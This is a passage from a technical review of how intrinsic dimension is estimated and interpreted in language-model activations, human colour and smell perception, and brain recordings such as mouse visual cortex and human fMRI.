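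These studies differ in which activations make up the point cloud, and that choice changes a layer's estimated dimension even for one model and one estimator. A researcher can take one activation from each of many prompts, usually at the last token, or all the activations from a single prompt. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, took the second approach with 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens each. They found dimensions of around 10, compared with around 40 for clouds built from many prompts. Shuffling the tokens of a prompt raised its peak dimension, whereas *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* reports that shuffling lowers the dimension of last-token clouds.

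Viswanathan and colleagues also compared each prompt's dimension with its average surprisal, the negative log probability that the model assigned to each actual next token. The two were positively correlated in all four models they tested, from the early layers on. They trace the link through the final layer, where a linear map turns the last activations into scores for every word in the vocabulary. The logarithm of the activations' dimension correlates at 0.98 with the logarithm of the scores' dimension. The scores' dimension correlates at 0.6 with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible words. In an idealised case, where every probability distribution over D words is equally likely, the average entropy is about log D − 0.42, which grows with D.

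The estimates can also help detect malicious prompts. A linear classifier given only the prompt's dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B separated malicious from harmless prompts with 90 to 94 percent accuracy on three datasets. Llama Guard, a model trained for this purpose, reached 53 to 80 percent. In one dataset, however, the harmless examples came from a different collection of text than the attacks, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Accuracy also fell for shorter prompts, to between 59 and 68 percent on one dataset.

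### Layers cannot add dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that none of these rising profiles can be tracking intrinsic dimension. A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number L, any two outputs are at most L times as far apart as their inputs. Linear maps, convolutions, common activation functions and normalisation layers are Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded.

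The argument uses the pointwise dimension at x, which is the exponent d if the probability that an activation falls within a distance ρ of x shrinks roughly like ρ^d as ρ goes to zero. TwoNN, the MLE and Gride are all meant to estimate d. A layer with Lipschitz constant L maps every activation within ρ of x to within Lρ of the output of x, so the output ball of radius Lρ holds at least as much probability as the input ball. If the output has dimension d′, then (Lρ)^d′ can't shrink faster than ρ^d. The factor L^d′ is fixed and stops mattering as ρ goes to zero, so d′ ≤ d, which means the layer can't increase the dimension.

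The true dimension must therefore stay level or fall from layer to layer. Estimates with a steady bias, such as always being half the true value, would also have to stay level or fall. Schulte and Rügamer reran TwoNN on image classifiers and found that the estimates rise in the early layers, even within a single category of images, so a mixture of categories with different dimensions can't explain the rise.

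For language models, they add a second argument. A vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts can be listed one by one, even though there are infinitely many. Each prompt produces one activation per position in each layer, so a layer's activations can be listed too, and a set of points that can be listed has dimension zero. By the strict definition, every layer of every language model therefore has dimension zero, and estimates of 20 or 40 are wrong no matter how good the sample is.

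In simulations, Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and the MLE underestimated the dimension by more as it grew. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the bias, and embedding the ball in a larger ambient space had little effect. The cause is that no realistic sample is dense in many dimensions. A ball with 1/5,000 of the volume of a larger one has 92 percent of its radius in 100 dimensions, compared with 1.4 percent in two, where volume means area. In high dimensions, the "local" neighbourhood is therefore almost as large as the whole dataset and extends past its edge, so the density inside it is far from constant.

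### Dimension at a finite scale

The theorem holds for infinitely small distances, but the estimators use the distances between sample points, where the factor L can matter a great deal. For example, if 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 10 metres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide, neighbours are about a centimetre apart, a hundred times the width of the strip, so TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer then stretches the width 100,000 times, the strip becomes a square of 10 by 10 metres, and TwoNN gives about 2. The estimate doubles even though the layer is Lipschitz and the exact dimension is 2 both before and after the stretch. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor brings the measured dimension down to one.

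The rise in the estimate reflects a real change in the data. Before the stretch, knowing how far along the strip a point lay was enough to place it to within a tenth of a millimetre. Afterwards, you need a second coordinate to place it that precisely. A finite-scale dimension describes how fast, at a stated value of r, the number of points within distance r grows as r increases. Roughly, it counts the directions in which the data extend farther than r. Layers can raise this number by stretching the data in directions where they previously extended too little to count.

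Facco and colleagues set out to count only the "soft" directions, in which a molecule moves freely. A simulated molecule of M atoms has 3M coordinates, and a perfect estimator with unlimited data would return 3M. Most of these coordinates barely change, however, because the atoms restrict one another's movement. For a short piece of RNA, they estimated about 9 soft directions. They considered the number well defined only if it held steady over a range of scales.

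The zero-dimension argument is also weaker at finite scales, and it would rule out too much. It would apply to digital images as well, because finitely many pixels with finitely many brightness levels can form only finitely many images. Schulte and Rügamer reply that light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas nothing lies between two words. That is a fair distinction between the inputs, but listing the prompts doesn't show whether the activations for thousands of contexts spread out like a line, a sheet or something larger at the scale of the distances between them.

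The Lipschitz argument has another gap for transformers. It compares a layer's complete output with its complete input. The estimates for image classifiers meet this condition because they used all the units of a layer. In a language model, the last token's activation also depends on the previous layer's activations at every earlier position, so the theorem doesn't apply to studies that follow the last token alone. The same problem arises in vision transformers that collect information about the image in an extra token. This token starts out identical for every image, so its activations begin as a single point, with dimension zero, and their dimension can only rise from there.

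So rising estimates don't track the exact dimension in image classifiers. They may still describe the data at a finite scale, but it is less clear what they describe there. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of rising estimates in three language models, using 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If the first two neighbours are typically at distances 10 and 11, the TwoNN estimate is about 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, the estimate rises to about 20.5.

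They connect this growth to the length of the activations, which increases similarly through the layers. But length can't be the whole explanation. Doubling every activation doubles every distance and leaves their ratios unchanged, and in their image classifiers the activations mostly got shorter. The ratios change only if the cloud of activations grows unevenly, for example by spreading in directions in which it was narrow. Schulte and Rügamer ruled out the ambient dimension as a cause because it was constant at 4,096, and the average angle between activations because it hardly changed.

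The closest match they found was with the entropy of the eigenvalues. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

For D equal eigenvalues, this measure equals log D, so like the participation ratio, it reflects the effective number of linear directions. In language models, vision transformers and older image networks, it rose and fell in much the same layers as the estimated dimension. The researchers conclude that the estimates reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

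Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives a possible reason. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two points is a sum of squared random numbers, one for each principal component, weighted by that component's variance. A standard approximation replaces this with a sum of equally weighted terms, and the number of terms is the participation ratio of the variances. TwoNN should then return about that number. The argument is heuristic and fails when points are dense. Hadfield's own measure applies the participation ratio formula to the square roots of the variances. For 1,000 points in a plane, it was 1.51, while TwoNN gave 1.94, close to the plane's two dimensions.

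Some evidence also counts against a purely linear explanation. Ansuini and colleagues could not find the rise and fall with PCA, or in representations they had artificially made linear. A match between two curves that each rise once and fall once is only weak evidence for the linear explanation, since many quantities could follow such a curve. One could test the explanation directly by generating Gaussian points with the same eigenvalues as each layer and running the estimator on them. Any difference from the estimate on the real activations would come from curvature, clusters or something else that the eigenvalues leave out.

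The finite-scale reading is the relevant one for named axes. An estimate of 20 means that, at the distance between neighbours, activations vary in about 20 independent ways. Three named axes can't record all of this variation, and even 20 might not be enough if the surface curves, as the torus does.

### Neighbours that share a word

A finite-scale estimate also depends on which activations lie within range. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) demonstrated this with nouns and prepositions in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They took 10,000 passages that ended in a noun and 10,000 that ended in a preposition, and ran Gride on Qwen3-8B's activations at the end of each passage, with k = 128, comparing the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they included more than 2,600 different words and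 the prepositions only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension, so the first result is not good evidence that nouns have richer meanings.

The explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together. With N passages and n different words, each word has m = N/n passages. If k is smaller than m, all k neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's activation varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once k/2 reaches m, both of the neighbours that Gride compares must belong to other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged, the global regime. The changeover starts at k = m, or

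n = N/k

In the first comparison, each preposition had about 230 passages on average and each noun fewer than four. With k = 128, the result for prepositions was mostly local and the result for nouns was global, so the two results measured different things.

To test the formula, they built eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each set with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, and ran Gride at six scales from k = 16 to k = 512. When they plotted the results against k/m, all six scales fell on nearly the same curve. The curve rose between k/m = 1 and k/m = 2, as the formula had predicted with no adjustable parameters. The rise came at the same place with the MLE, in models from other families, and for a mixture of word classes. The clustering was almost perfect in the early and middle layers. In the last layers, only 20 to 40 percent of nearest neighbours in the most varied sets shared a word,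 which was still far more than chance.

Sets with more nouns had a lower dimension in the local regime, probably because each word's cluster then contained fewer points. In the global regime they had a higher dimension, up to a ceiling. At k = 512, the estimates for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost the same, which suggests that the dimension had levelled off.

The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes and at every scale, so neither the choice of k nor the variety of words can explain it. A second, sharper peak near the output appeared only in datasets at the changeover between the regimes. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to clusters loosening in the late layers, which moves the estimate from one regime to the other partway through the network. A researcher who tested one dataset at one scale could easily have mistaken the second peak for a stage of processing.

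## Dimensions of colour and smell in human perception

The estimators above infer dimension from how points scatter, so their estimates change with the sample, the noise and the scale. Human colour vision allows a more direct test. A person views a test light beside a mixture of a few fixed lights, called primaries, and adjusts the amount of each primary until the two sides look the same. The dimension of colour is the smallest number of primaries that can match every test light.

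### Matching colours with three lights

People with typical vision can match any test light with three suitable primaries, but not with two. Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, dates the experimental proof to the 17th century. For some test lights, the person has to add one primary to the test light instead of the mixture, which counts as a negative amount of that primary.

A light can have a different power at every wavelength, so describing it fully takes infinitely many numbers. The retina reduces these to three, because it has three types of cone, the receptors for colour. Each type adds up the light's power over all wavelengths, weighted by its own sensitivity:

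c_k = ∫ S(λ) a_k(λ) dλ, for k = 1, 2, 3

Here S(λ) is the light's power at wavelength λ, and a_k(λ) is the sensitivity of the k-th type of cone. Two lights that produce the same three responses look identical, even if their spectra are very different. The response to a mixture is the sum of the responses to its parts, so finding a match means solving three equations for three unknown amounts.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one unit of a red primary produces the cone responses (4, 1, 0), one of green (2, 4, 0) and one of blue (0, 1, 4), and that the test light produces (2, 12, 4). Matching the test light takes three units of green, one of blue and minus one of red. The person subtracts red by adding one unit of it to the test patch, and both patches then produce (6, 13, 4). Green and blue alone can't match the test light, because matching the third cone response takes one unit of blue,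 and matching the first then takes one unit of green while matching the second takes 2.75.

The colour-matching equations have a solution for every test light as long as no primary can be matched by the other two. Countless sets of three primaries meet this condition, and a 3 × 3 matrix converts the amounts for one set into the amounts for another. Colour matching therefore shows that there are three dimensions but doesn't determine the axes. The cone sensitivities aren't uniquely determined either, since any three independent weighted sums of them would predict the same matches.

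In the paper's published peer review, the reviewers objected that cone responses describe the eye rather than perception, which is classically described by hue, lightness and saturation. Meister replied that the two descriptions are directly related, and that people can compare two colour patches without having a name for either. Both descriptions have three coordinates, but hue is circular, so distances along it don't behave like distances along a straight axis.

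### Maps from judgments of similarity

Few other kinds of perception have a matching experiment as clean as this one. Researchers often ask people how different pairs of items seem and use multidimensional scaling (MDS) to turn the answers into a map. If δᵢⱼ is the rated dissimilarity of items i and j, MDS places the items in a space of D dimensions so that the distances dᵢⱼ between them come as close as possible to the ratings. A common measure of the remaining misfit is stress:

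stress = √( Σ(dᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² )

A computer starts from a rough arrangement and moves the points until no small move lowers the stress. Three items with dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 2 fit on a line. If all three dissimilarities are 1, the items form a triangle, which needs a plane. In general, n equally dissimilar items need n − 1 dimensions, so four items need three.

The researcher chooses D, the number of dimensions, and the lowest achievable stress never rises as D increases. The traditional rule is to plot stress against D and stop at the bend, where adding dimensions starts to reduce stress only slightly. But many real curves have no clear bend, and extra dimensions also fit random errors in the ratings. For example, twenty items give 190 pairs to rate. A two-dimensional map of the items has 37 adjustable numbers, which is two per item minus three, because sliding or rotating the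 whole map changes no distances. A ten-dimensional map has 145, enough to fit much of the error in the 190 ratings.

Held-out prediction guards against using too many dimensions. The researcher hides some of the ratings, builds a map from the rest for each number of dimensions, D, and checks how well distances on the map predict the hidden ratings. The prediction error falls while new dimensions capture something consistent and rises once they mostly fit noise. The D with the lowest error is the number of dimensions the data can support, which may be smaller than the true number if the ratings are few or noisy. This D also depends on the items rated, since a set of only fruit smells can't reveal a smoky dimension.

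The dimensions in multidimensional scaling (MDS) are straight axes, so a circle of hues needs two of them, as does the ring of days. Rotating an MDS map doesn't change the distances between its points, so interpreting its axes requires comparing them with other information.

In *Categorical Dimensions of Human Odor Descriptor Space Revealed by Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2013), Castro, Ramanathan and Chennubhotla note that early multidimensional scaling work on smell produced a two-dimensional map. In *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026), Mascart, Tran and colleagues think the spaces derived from people's similarity judgments of odours are too simple.

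### A trillion smells or ten

Textbooks long stated that people can distinguish about 10,000 smells. In *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli*, Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues (2014) trace this figure to a 1927 study that proposed four elementary odour sensations as named axes and assumed that people could rate each on a nine-point scale. That gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, which later writers rounded up to 10,000.

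To replace this figure with a measurement, Bushdid and colleagues made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 components from 128 odorous molecules of equal strength. They gave 26 people three vials at a time, two with the same mixture and one with a different one, and asked them to find the odd one out. They tested 260 pairs of mixtures with varying overlap. For 148 pairs, at least 14 of the 26 people chose the right vial, whereas about nine would by guessing. A straight line fitted to the results implied that most people can tell two mixtures apart if they share less than 51 percent of their components.

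The step from 148 pairs to a trillion smells is a calculation. The 128 molecules can form 1.54 × 10²⁹ mixtures of 30. The researchers treated these as points in a space and asked how many balls, each as wide as the smallest noticeable difference, would fit into it. The number of mixtures within r replacements of a given mixture is

Σ C(30, R) · C(98, R), summing over R from 0 to r

because each new mixture requires choosing R of the 30 components to remove and R of the 98 unused molecules to add. The radius r is half the noticeable difference of about 14.7 components, or a little over 7. Interpolating between 7 and 8 gives about 9 × 10¹⁶ mixtures per ball, and dividing the total by this gives 1.72 × 10¹² distinguishable smells.

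Meister tested the method on simulated senses for which the right answer is known. The first belonged to a toy microbe that scores every odour as +1 or −1 and adds up the scores of a mixture. It has one response for totals above 2, another for totals below −2, and a third for everything in between. Two 30-odour mixtures that shared 15 components produced different responses half the time. From this result, the formula gives about 900 billion distinguishable odours, although the microbe can distinguish only three.

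The method also failed on a simulation of human colour vision, which has a continuous range of responses in three dimensions. The simulation could distinguish a million colours, but the method estimated more than 10²⁷. One reviewer considered the microbe a trick because it has only three responses by definition, but that objection does not apply to the colour simulation.

In a third simulation, Meister assigned each of the 128 molecules a random direction on a circle, represented a mixture by the average direction of its components, and added random noise to the angle. This model has one dimension, and the amount of noise is its only adjustable parameter. With noise of 0.4 radians, almost all of the human results fell within one standard deviation of the simulated ones. At most ten distinguishable smells fit around this circle. The experiment therefore can't rule out that people distinguish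 only ten smells, though nobody believes this. The number of distinguishable smells that fits the data grows roughly exponentially with the dimension of the model, so the same results are compatible with ten smells, a trillion, or anything in between.

The error is to assume that every ball in the packing has its own smell. The experiment shows only that neighbouring balls tend to smell different; distant ones may smell the same. Similarly, pennies could cover a desk in staggered rows, with their colour changing from left to right but not from front to back. Every penny could then differ in colour from the ones it touches, yet 100 colours would be enough for roughly 100 × 100 pennies. In 128 dimensions, 100 colours would be enough for about 100¹²⁸ balls. Studies of colour vision avoid this problem because they work along known dimensions. If light A looks redder than B and B looks redder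 than C, then A looks redder than C, so researchers don't have to compare every pair.

Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, found a separate statistical fault. The method counts a pair as distinguishable if people do significantly better than chance, and a smaller advantage is significant in a larger study. With the original threshold and the same performance, testing 5 pairs of each type instead of 20 would have given an estimate of fewer than 5,000 smells, and testing 185 would have given all 10²⁹. They also point out that the packing formula gives an upper limit, so even if the rest of the method were sound, it would show that people can distinguish at most a trillion smells, not at least a trillion.

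The original authors replied that any exponential formula is sensitive in this way, and that they had meant to estimate only the order of magnitude. This defence is weak because modest changes to the study shift the estimate by 25 orders of magnitude. On the main point, they agreed that their method assumes a high-dimensional smell space and that they should have said so. They calculated that the result holds if smell has at least 25 dimensions. They consider this plausible because people have about 400 types of odour receptor, and the olfactory system keeps the signals from different types strictly separate.

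In colour vision, the number of receptor types equals the number of dimensions. But receptors set only an upper limit, and Meister gives two cases in which perception has far fewer dimensions. The bacterium *E. coli* has five types of chemical receptor, but they all affect the concentration of a single molecule that controls its movement. Human skin has millions of touch receptors at the roots of its hairs, yet two strokes of a hairbrush feel much the same, although they surely activate different patterns of receptors. An animal may need many receptors simply to detect many different molecules.

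Some evidence also suggests that smell has fewer than 25 dimensions. Mixtures of more than about 20 diverse odours tend to smell alike even when they share no components, and Meister infers from this that smell has around 20 dimensions or fewer. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* (Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that describes each odour with about 20 numbers and successfully predicted which different mixtures would smell the same to people. Such mixtures are like lights with different spectra that look identical. This result suggests that about 20 numbers may be enough, though the model could still miss dimensions that its test mixtures didn't vary.

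Meister also proposes measuring the dimension around a single point. Start with a mixture of N odours, each at half strength, and change their amounts slightly. If x lists the changes, the ease of telling the new mixture from the original is approximately

d = xᵀSx

where S is an N × N matrix of sensitivities. Because S is symmetric, it has N(N + 1)/2 unknown entries, so 20 odours require measurements in 210 directions. A few large eigenvalues of S would show that people notice changes in only a few directions, while similar eigenvalues throughout would mean that smell has at least N dimensions there. This is the nearest equivalent to the colour experiment, because it relies on what people can tell apart and not on the words they use. In an interview with Caltech, Meister guessed that the answer would be 10 or 20.

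### What the odour words show

Most estimates of how many dimensions smell has rely on words. In 1985 Andrew Dravnieks published an atlas of ratings by about 150 people, who judged how well each of 146 descriptors applied to an odour. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* lists "sooty", "burnt rubber" and "wet dog" among the descriptors. The atlas covers 144 odours that consist of a single type of molecule, and the ratings make each one a point in a space of 146 dimensions. Several teams have analysed these points and reached different estimates.

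Koulakov, Kolterman and colleagues (2011), in *In search of the structure of human olfactory space*, began with principal components. The first three held 52 percent of the variance, but seen from a certain angle the points formed a C, which suggested a bent sheet. They therefore fitted a curved surface with two coordinates, u and v, for each odour:

y = a + b₁u + b₂v + c₁u² + c₂uv + c₃v²

Here y is the list of 146 ratings, and a, b and c are fitted lists of the same length. This surface accounted for 56 percent of the variance, more than the three flat components did. Allowing up to ten coordinates raised the share to 81 percent. The researchers estimated that another 7 percent was noise from the limited number of raters, which left about 12 percent that such surfaces could not capture. Koulakov and Rinberg (2013), in *The structure of human olfactory space*, propose that curved surfaces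 of this kind represent the spaces that the human sense of smell samples, for mixtures as well as single molecules.

Allowing for curvature greatly affects the count. Because the formula includes squares and products, a surface with two coordinates can have a linear dimension of up to five, and one with ten coordinates can have up to 65.

More coordinates also make overfitting easier. Koulakov and colleagues obtained the 81 percent figure by leaving out one odour at a time, fitting the surface to the rest, and measuring how far the missing odour lay from it. On the same test, the figure for the two-dimensional surface was 51 percent. The test shows that the surface passes near new odours, but it doesn't predict how they will smell, because it uses each new odour's own ratings to find the nearest point on the surface.

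Castro and colleagues analysed the same ratings with non-negative matrix factorisation. The method approximates the table of ratings A as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ WH

Each column of W is a group of descriptors that tend to apply together, and each column of H lists how much of each group an odour contains. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so an odour is a sum of qualities. Each axis therefore runs from the absence of a quality to its presence, whereas a principal component usually runs from one quality to an opposite one. With ten groups, the results included fragrant, woody, fruity, chemical, minty and lemon. Most odours belonged mainly to one group, which suggests that smells form clusters instead of a smooth surface.

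Banning negative numbers itself favours short, distinct groups of words. But when Castro and colleagues scrambled the ratings, the clear and repeatable groups disappeared, so the method didn't create them on its own. The choice of ten dimensions is less certain. They stopped at the point where another dimension explained no more than it did in scrambled data, a rule similar to parallel analysis. They also checked how consistently repeated runs sorted the odours and words into the same groups, but this supported many different numbers of dimensions. They conclude that no single criterion settles the question and that several choices are justifiable.

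The choice of descriptors also affects the measured dimensionality. Suppose smell had three independent and equally important qualities, and a list had eight synonyms for the first and one word for each of the others. If every word's ratings have variance 1, the eigenvalues are 8, 1 and 1. The first component then accounts for 80 percent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. With one word for each quality, the ratio would be 3 for the same people and the same smells. A quality with no word on the list would not be counted. Castro and colleagues likewise warn that a fixed vocabulary may hide the true complexity of smell.

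Mascart and colleagues looked for such missing information in free descriptions that different people had written of the same molecules. They used a language model to turn both the descriptions and separate lists of labels into sentences, then used a second model, trained on odour descriptions, to compare those sentences. Two people's descriptions of a molecule resembled each other more than they resembled the sentences made from labels. The labels therefore seem to leave something out, though part of the difference could be stylistic, since sentences built from a list may read differently from those based on a description.

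They also compared six existing and new odour spaces, four from neural networks and two from tables of labels. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the pair of directions, one from each space, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on. Adding up the squared correlations gives an effective number of shared dimensions. Two networks that predict odours from molecular structure, DeepNose and an open copy of the Principal Odor Map, shared about 21 dimensions. A space built from free descriptions shared 13 with DeepNose and 15 with the copy of the Principal Odor Map.

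These numbers are higher than the roughly six dimensions that Mascart and colleagues cite for ratings like those in the atlas, but they measure something else. Canonical correlation ignores variance, so a faint shared direction counts as much as a strong one. Chance adds little when there are many molecules. Two unrelated 50-dimensional spaces, for example, would score about 2.5 on 1,000 molecules. But two networks may agree because they learned from similar labels, or because both track chemical properties that people can't smell, so the figure of 21 doesn't count the dimensions of human smell.

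### Pleasantness as the leading axis

The analyses agree most closely on pleasantness. Secundo, Snitz and Sobel (2014), in *The perceptual logic of smell*, report that the first principal component of the atlas explains about 30 percent of the variance and runs from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Researchers named the component afterwards, based on a separate test. *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size* reports that the distances between nine selected odours along the component correlated with the differences in how pleasant a panel found them.

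The axis also has a correlation of 0.49 with the main axis of variation in the odours' molecular structure, so it is not only a product of the word list. Secundo and colleagues used molecular structure to predict a modest part of how pleasant people in different cultures found an odour.

Pleasantness can be the first principal component of odour ratings without holding most of the variance, because the first component only has to hold more than any other. If pleasantness holds 30 percent and seven further directions hold 10 percent each, 70 percent of the variance lies outside pleasantness, and the participation ratio is about 6. Rating odours on a list of words also favours pleasantness, because many descriptors, such as "fragrant", "putrid" and "rancid", express a judgment as well as a quality. Ratings on these words are correlated, which adds to the variance along one direction.

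Allowing too few dimensions can also make smell seem to vary only in pleasantness. When Castro and colleagues restricted their factorisation to two groups, most odours fell along a continuum much like the first principal component. With ten groups, "sickening" was the top word in two of them, appearing with "rancid" and "sweaty" in one and with "garlic, onion" and "burnt rubber" in the other. A pleasantness axis would put both groups near the same end, although most people can tell the smell of sweat from that of burning rubber.

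## Dimensions measured in brain recordings

Odour ratings can reveal only the qualities that the word list covers. Brain recordings don't depend on words, but the choice of neurons, stimuli and task similarly limits what they can reveal.

### Few neurons, few stimuli, simple tasks

A recording of N neurons can't have more than N linear dimensions, and the average responses to P stimuli can't have more than P − 1 after the researcher subtracts the overall mean. Suppose a monkey reaches for eight targets, and a researcher averages each neuron's activity over all reaches to the same target. The eight averages then span at most seven dimensions, even if activity in the monkey's motor cortex can vary along many more.

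Simple tasks lower the measured number of dimensions further. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* that several studies of animals in such tasks reported about ten dimensions or fewer. Perich notes in The Transmitter that motor cortex activity appears to have more dimensions during a broad range of movements than during the point-to-point reaching tasks common in the mid-2000s.

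To see how much the task alone affects dimensionality, Fadanni and colleagues trained artificial networks of 256 recurrent units, which feed their activity back to one another, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network had to respond in the same direction as a stimulus. Its activity formed a cone, with time running along the axis and response direction around it. They estimated the cone's intrinsic dimension at 2.35, but parallel analysis gave seven linear dimensions because the cone was curved. For most networks across the 20 tasks, the estimated intrinsic dimension was between two and four. A low dimension in such an experiment may therefore reflect the task more than the network.

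### Cross-validated PCA

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, relaxed these limits. In awake mice, they recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The mice could run on a floating ball while 2,800 natural images appeared for half a second each.

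A neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and ordinary PCA mixes this variation with the differences between images. Stringer and colleagues therefore showed every image twice and used cross-validated PCA (cvPCA):

1. Put the responses to the first showing in one table and the responses to the second in another, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Subtract each neuron's mean.
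2. Run PCA on the first table to find the directions u₁, u₂ and so on.
3. Project both tables onto a direction uₙ, which gives each image i two scores, aᵢ from the first showing and bᵢ from the second.
4. Multiply each image's two scores and average the products over all P images:

λ̂ₙ = (1/P) Σ aᵢbᵢ

Independent noise averages out of these products, as it does in the correction that Chun and colleagues based on the same idea. If the images contribute a variance of 1 along some direction and noise contributes 3, ordinary PCA gives a variance of 4 and cvPCA gives about 1.

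The variance that remained after this step fell as a power law:

λₙ = c / n^α

The exponent α was close to 1, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth. The power law persisted when Stringer and colleagues whitened the images, which removes the power-law spectrum that natural images themselves have, so that spectrum alone doesn't explain the neural power law. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 in macaques too, though from only 166 neurons.

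### Why a power law has no natural cut-off

A power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line, so it has no bend to mark where to stop counting dimensions. If the exponent α is exactly 1, components 11 to 100 together hold about as much variance as components 101 to 1,000, or 1,001 to 10,000. The number of dimensions counted therefore depends on how many directions the researcher can measure.

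| Directions measured | Variance in the first ten | Components holding 90% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 473 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 30% | about 3,760 | 58 |

If the variance instead declined exponentially, with each component having 10 percent less than the one before, the first 22 components would hold 90 percent of the variance whether the researcher measured 100 directions or 10,000.

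Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent as a compromise. A population of neurons carries the most information if it spreads its variance evenly over all directions. But if the variance falls more slowly than 1/n, the code is no longer smooth, and similar images can produce widely different activity. A spectrum with an exponent of 1 is the flattest one that avoids this problem.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, dispute the exponent. Noise can rotate the directions that PCA finds away from those in which the images cause the most variation, and cvPCA then measures the signal along the wrong directions. Their alternative doesn't need the directions. It estimates the averages of the eigenvalues' powers,

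m_p = (1/N) Σ λᵢ^p

for several values of p, and then looks for a spectrum that matches them. They proved that the estimates of these averages are unbiased. On simulated data that matched seven of the mouse recordings, cvPCA gave exponents that were too low, while the new method recovered the true ones.

In the real recordings, the new method found that the eigenvalues follow a broken power law, declining slowly at first and then more steeply. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives exponents of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest. Pospisil and Pillow conclude that the representation has fewer dimensions than Stringer and colleagues thought, with ten components accounting for about 30 percent of the variance.

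That 30 percent doesn't distinguish the two accounts, since an unbroken 1/n law over 10,000 directions gives the same share. With exponents of exactly 0.5 and 1.2, the broken law has a steeper tail, so about 1,730 components hold 90 percent of the variance, fewer than half of the 3,760 in the table. Its participation ratio, however, is higher, at about 78 compared with 58, because its first ten eigenvalues are more nearly equal. Which spectrum is lower-dimensional therefore depends on the measure, but for both spectra, ten axes leave out most of the variance.

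Not all the leading components have obvious names either. Some track the orientation and fineness of stripes, the classic properties V1 neurons respond to, but classic models don't explain others. Still, in the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), both classic models and deep networks predicted the components more than 25 percent better than they predicted single neurons.

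### A shared spectrum in human brains

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) looked for a power law in fMRI scans of eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them several times. The scans divide the brain into small cubes called voxels, and between 12,000 and 18,000 voxels per person responded to the images.

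Two people's voxels don't correspond one to one, so the researchers aligned the brains by their responses. Let X and Y hold two people's responses to the same n images, with one row per image and one column per voxel. The researchers took seven-eighths of the images and factored the covariance between the two people's voxels:

XᵀY / n = UΣVᵀ

Each column of U is a pattern of weights over the first person's voxels, and the matching column of V is a pattern over the second person's. The pairs are ordered by how strongly the responses projected onto them covary across images, starting with the strongest. The researchers then projected the responses to the remaining images onto each pair and measured the covariance again. If a pair matched only by chance in the first set, its covariance in the second set is zero on average. They repeated the procedure until every image had been used for testing.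 To measure one person's spectrum, they used that person's responses to two showings of the same images as X and Y.

Within each person, the covariance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude, from the first dimension to the thousands. Between people, the power law covered slightly more than two orders of magnitude, because only 766 images were available for all eight people. When the researchers matched the brains by anatomy instead, they detected only about ten shared dimensions. They found similar shared spectra in a second set of human scans and in electrode recordings from two macaques.

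At high ranks, single dimensions were too noisy to detect, so Gauthaman and colleagues averaged them in bins that grew wider with rank. A positive average over thousands of dimensions shows that some carry information about the images, but not that all do. The researchers acknowledge that a different long-tailed curve might fit as well as a power law, and that a curved shape with fewer intrinsic dimensions could produce the same linear spectrum.

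The exponent was about 1.6 within people. It isn't comparable with the mouse exponent, because this method also requires the dimensions to generalise to new images. Taken at face value, an exponent of 1.6 means that the first ten of 10,000 dimensions hold about 82 percent of the reliable variance. Gauthaman and colleagues argue that the remaining dimensions hold much of the information even though they hold little of the variance.

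Common methods of comparing brains miss these dimensions. Representational similarity analysis, for example, measures how similar one person's responses are for every pair of images, then correlates those similarities with another person's. When Gauthaman and colleagues reduced one person's data to ten principal components, the correlation hardly changed. We therefore can't tell from a high correlation whether two brains share ten dimensions or a thousand.

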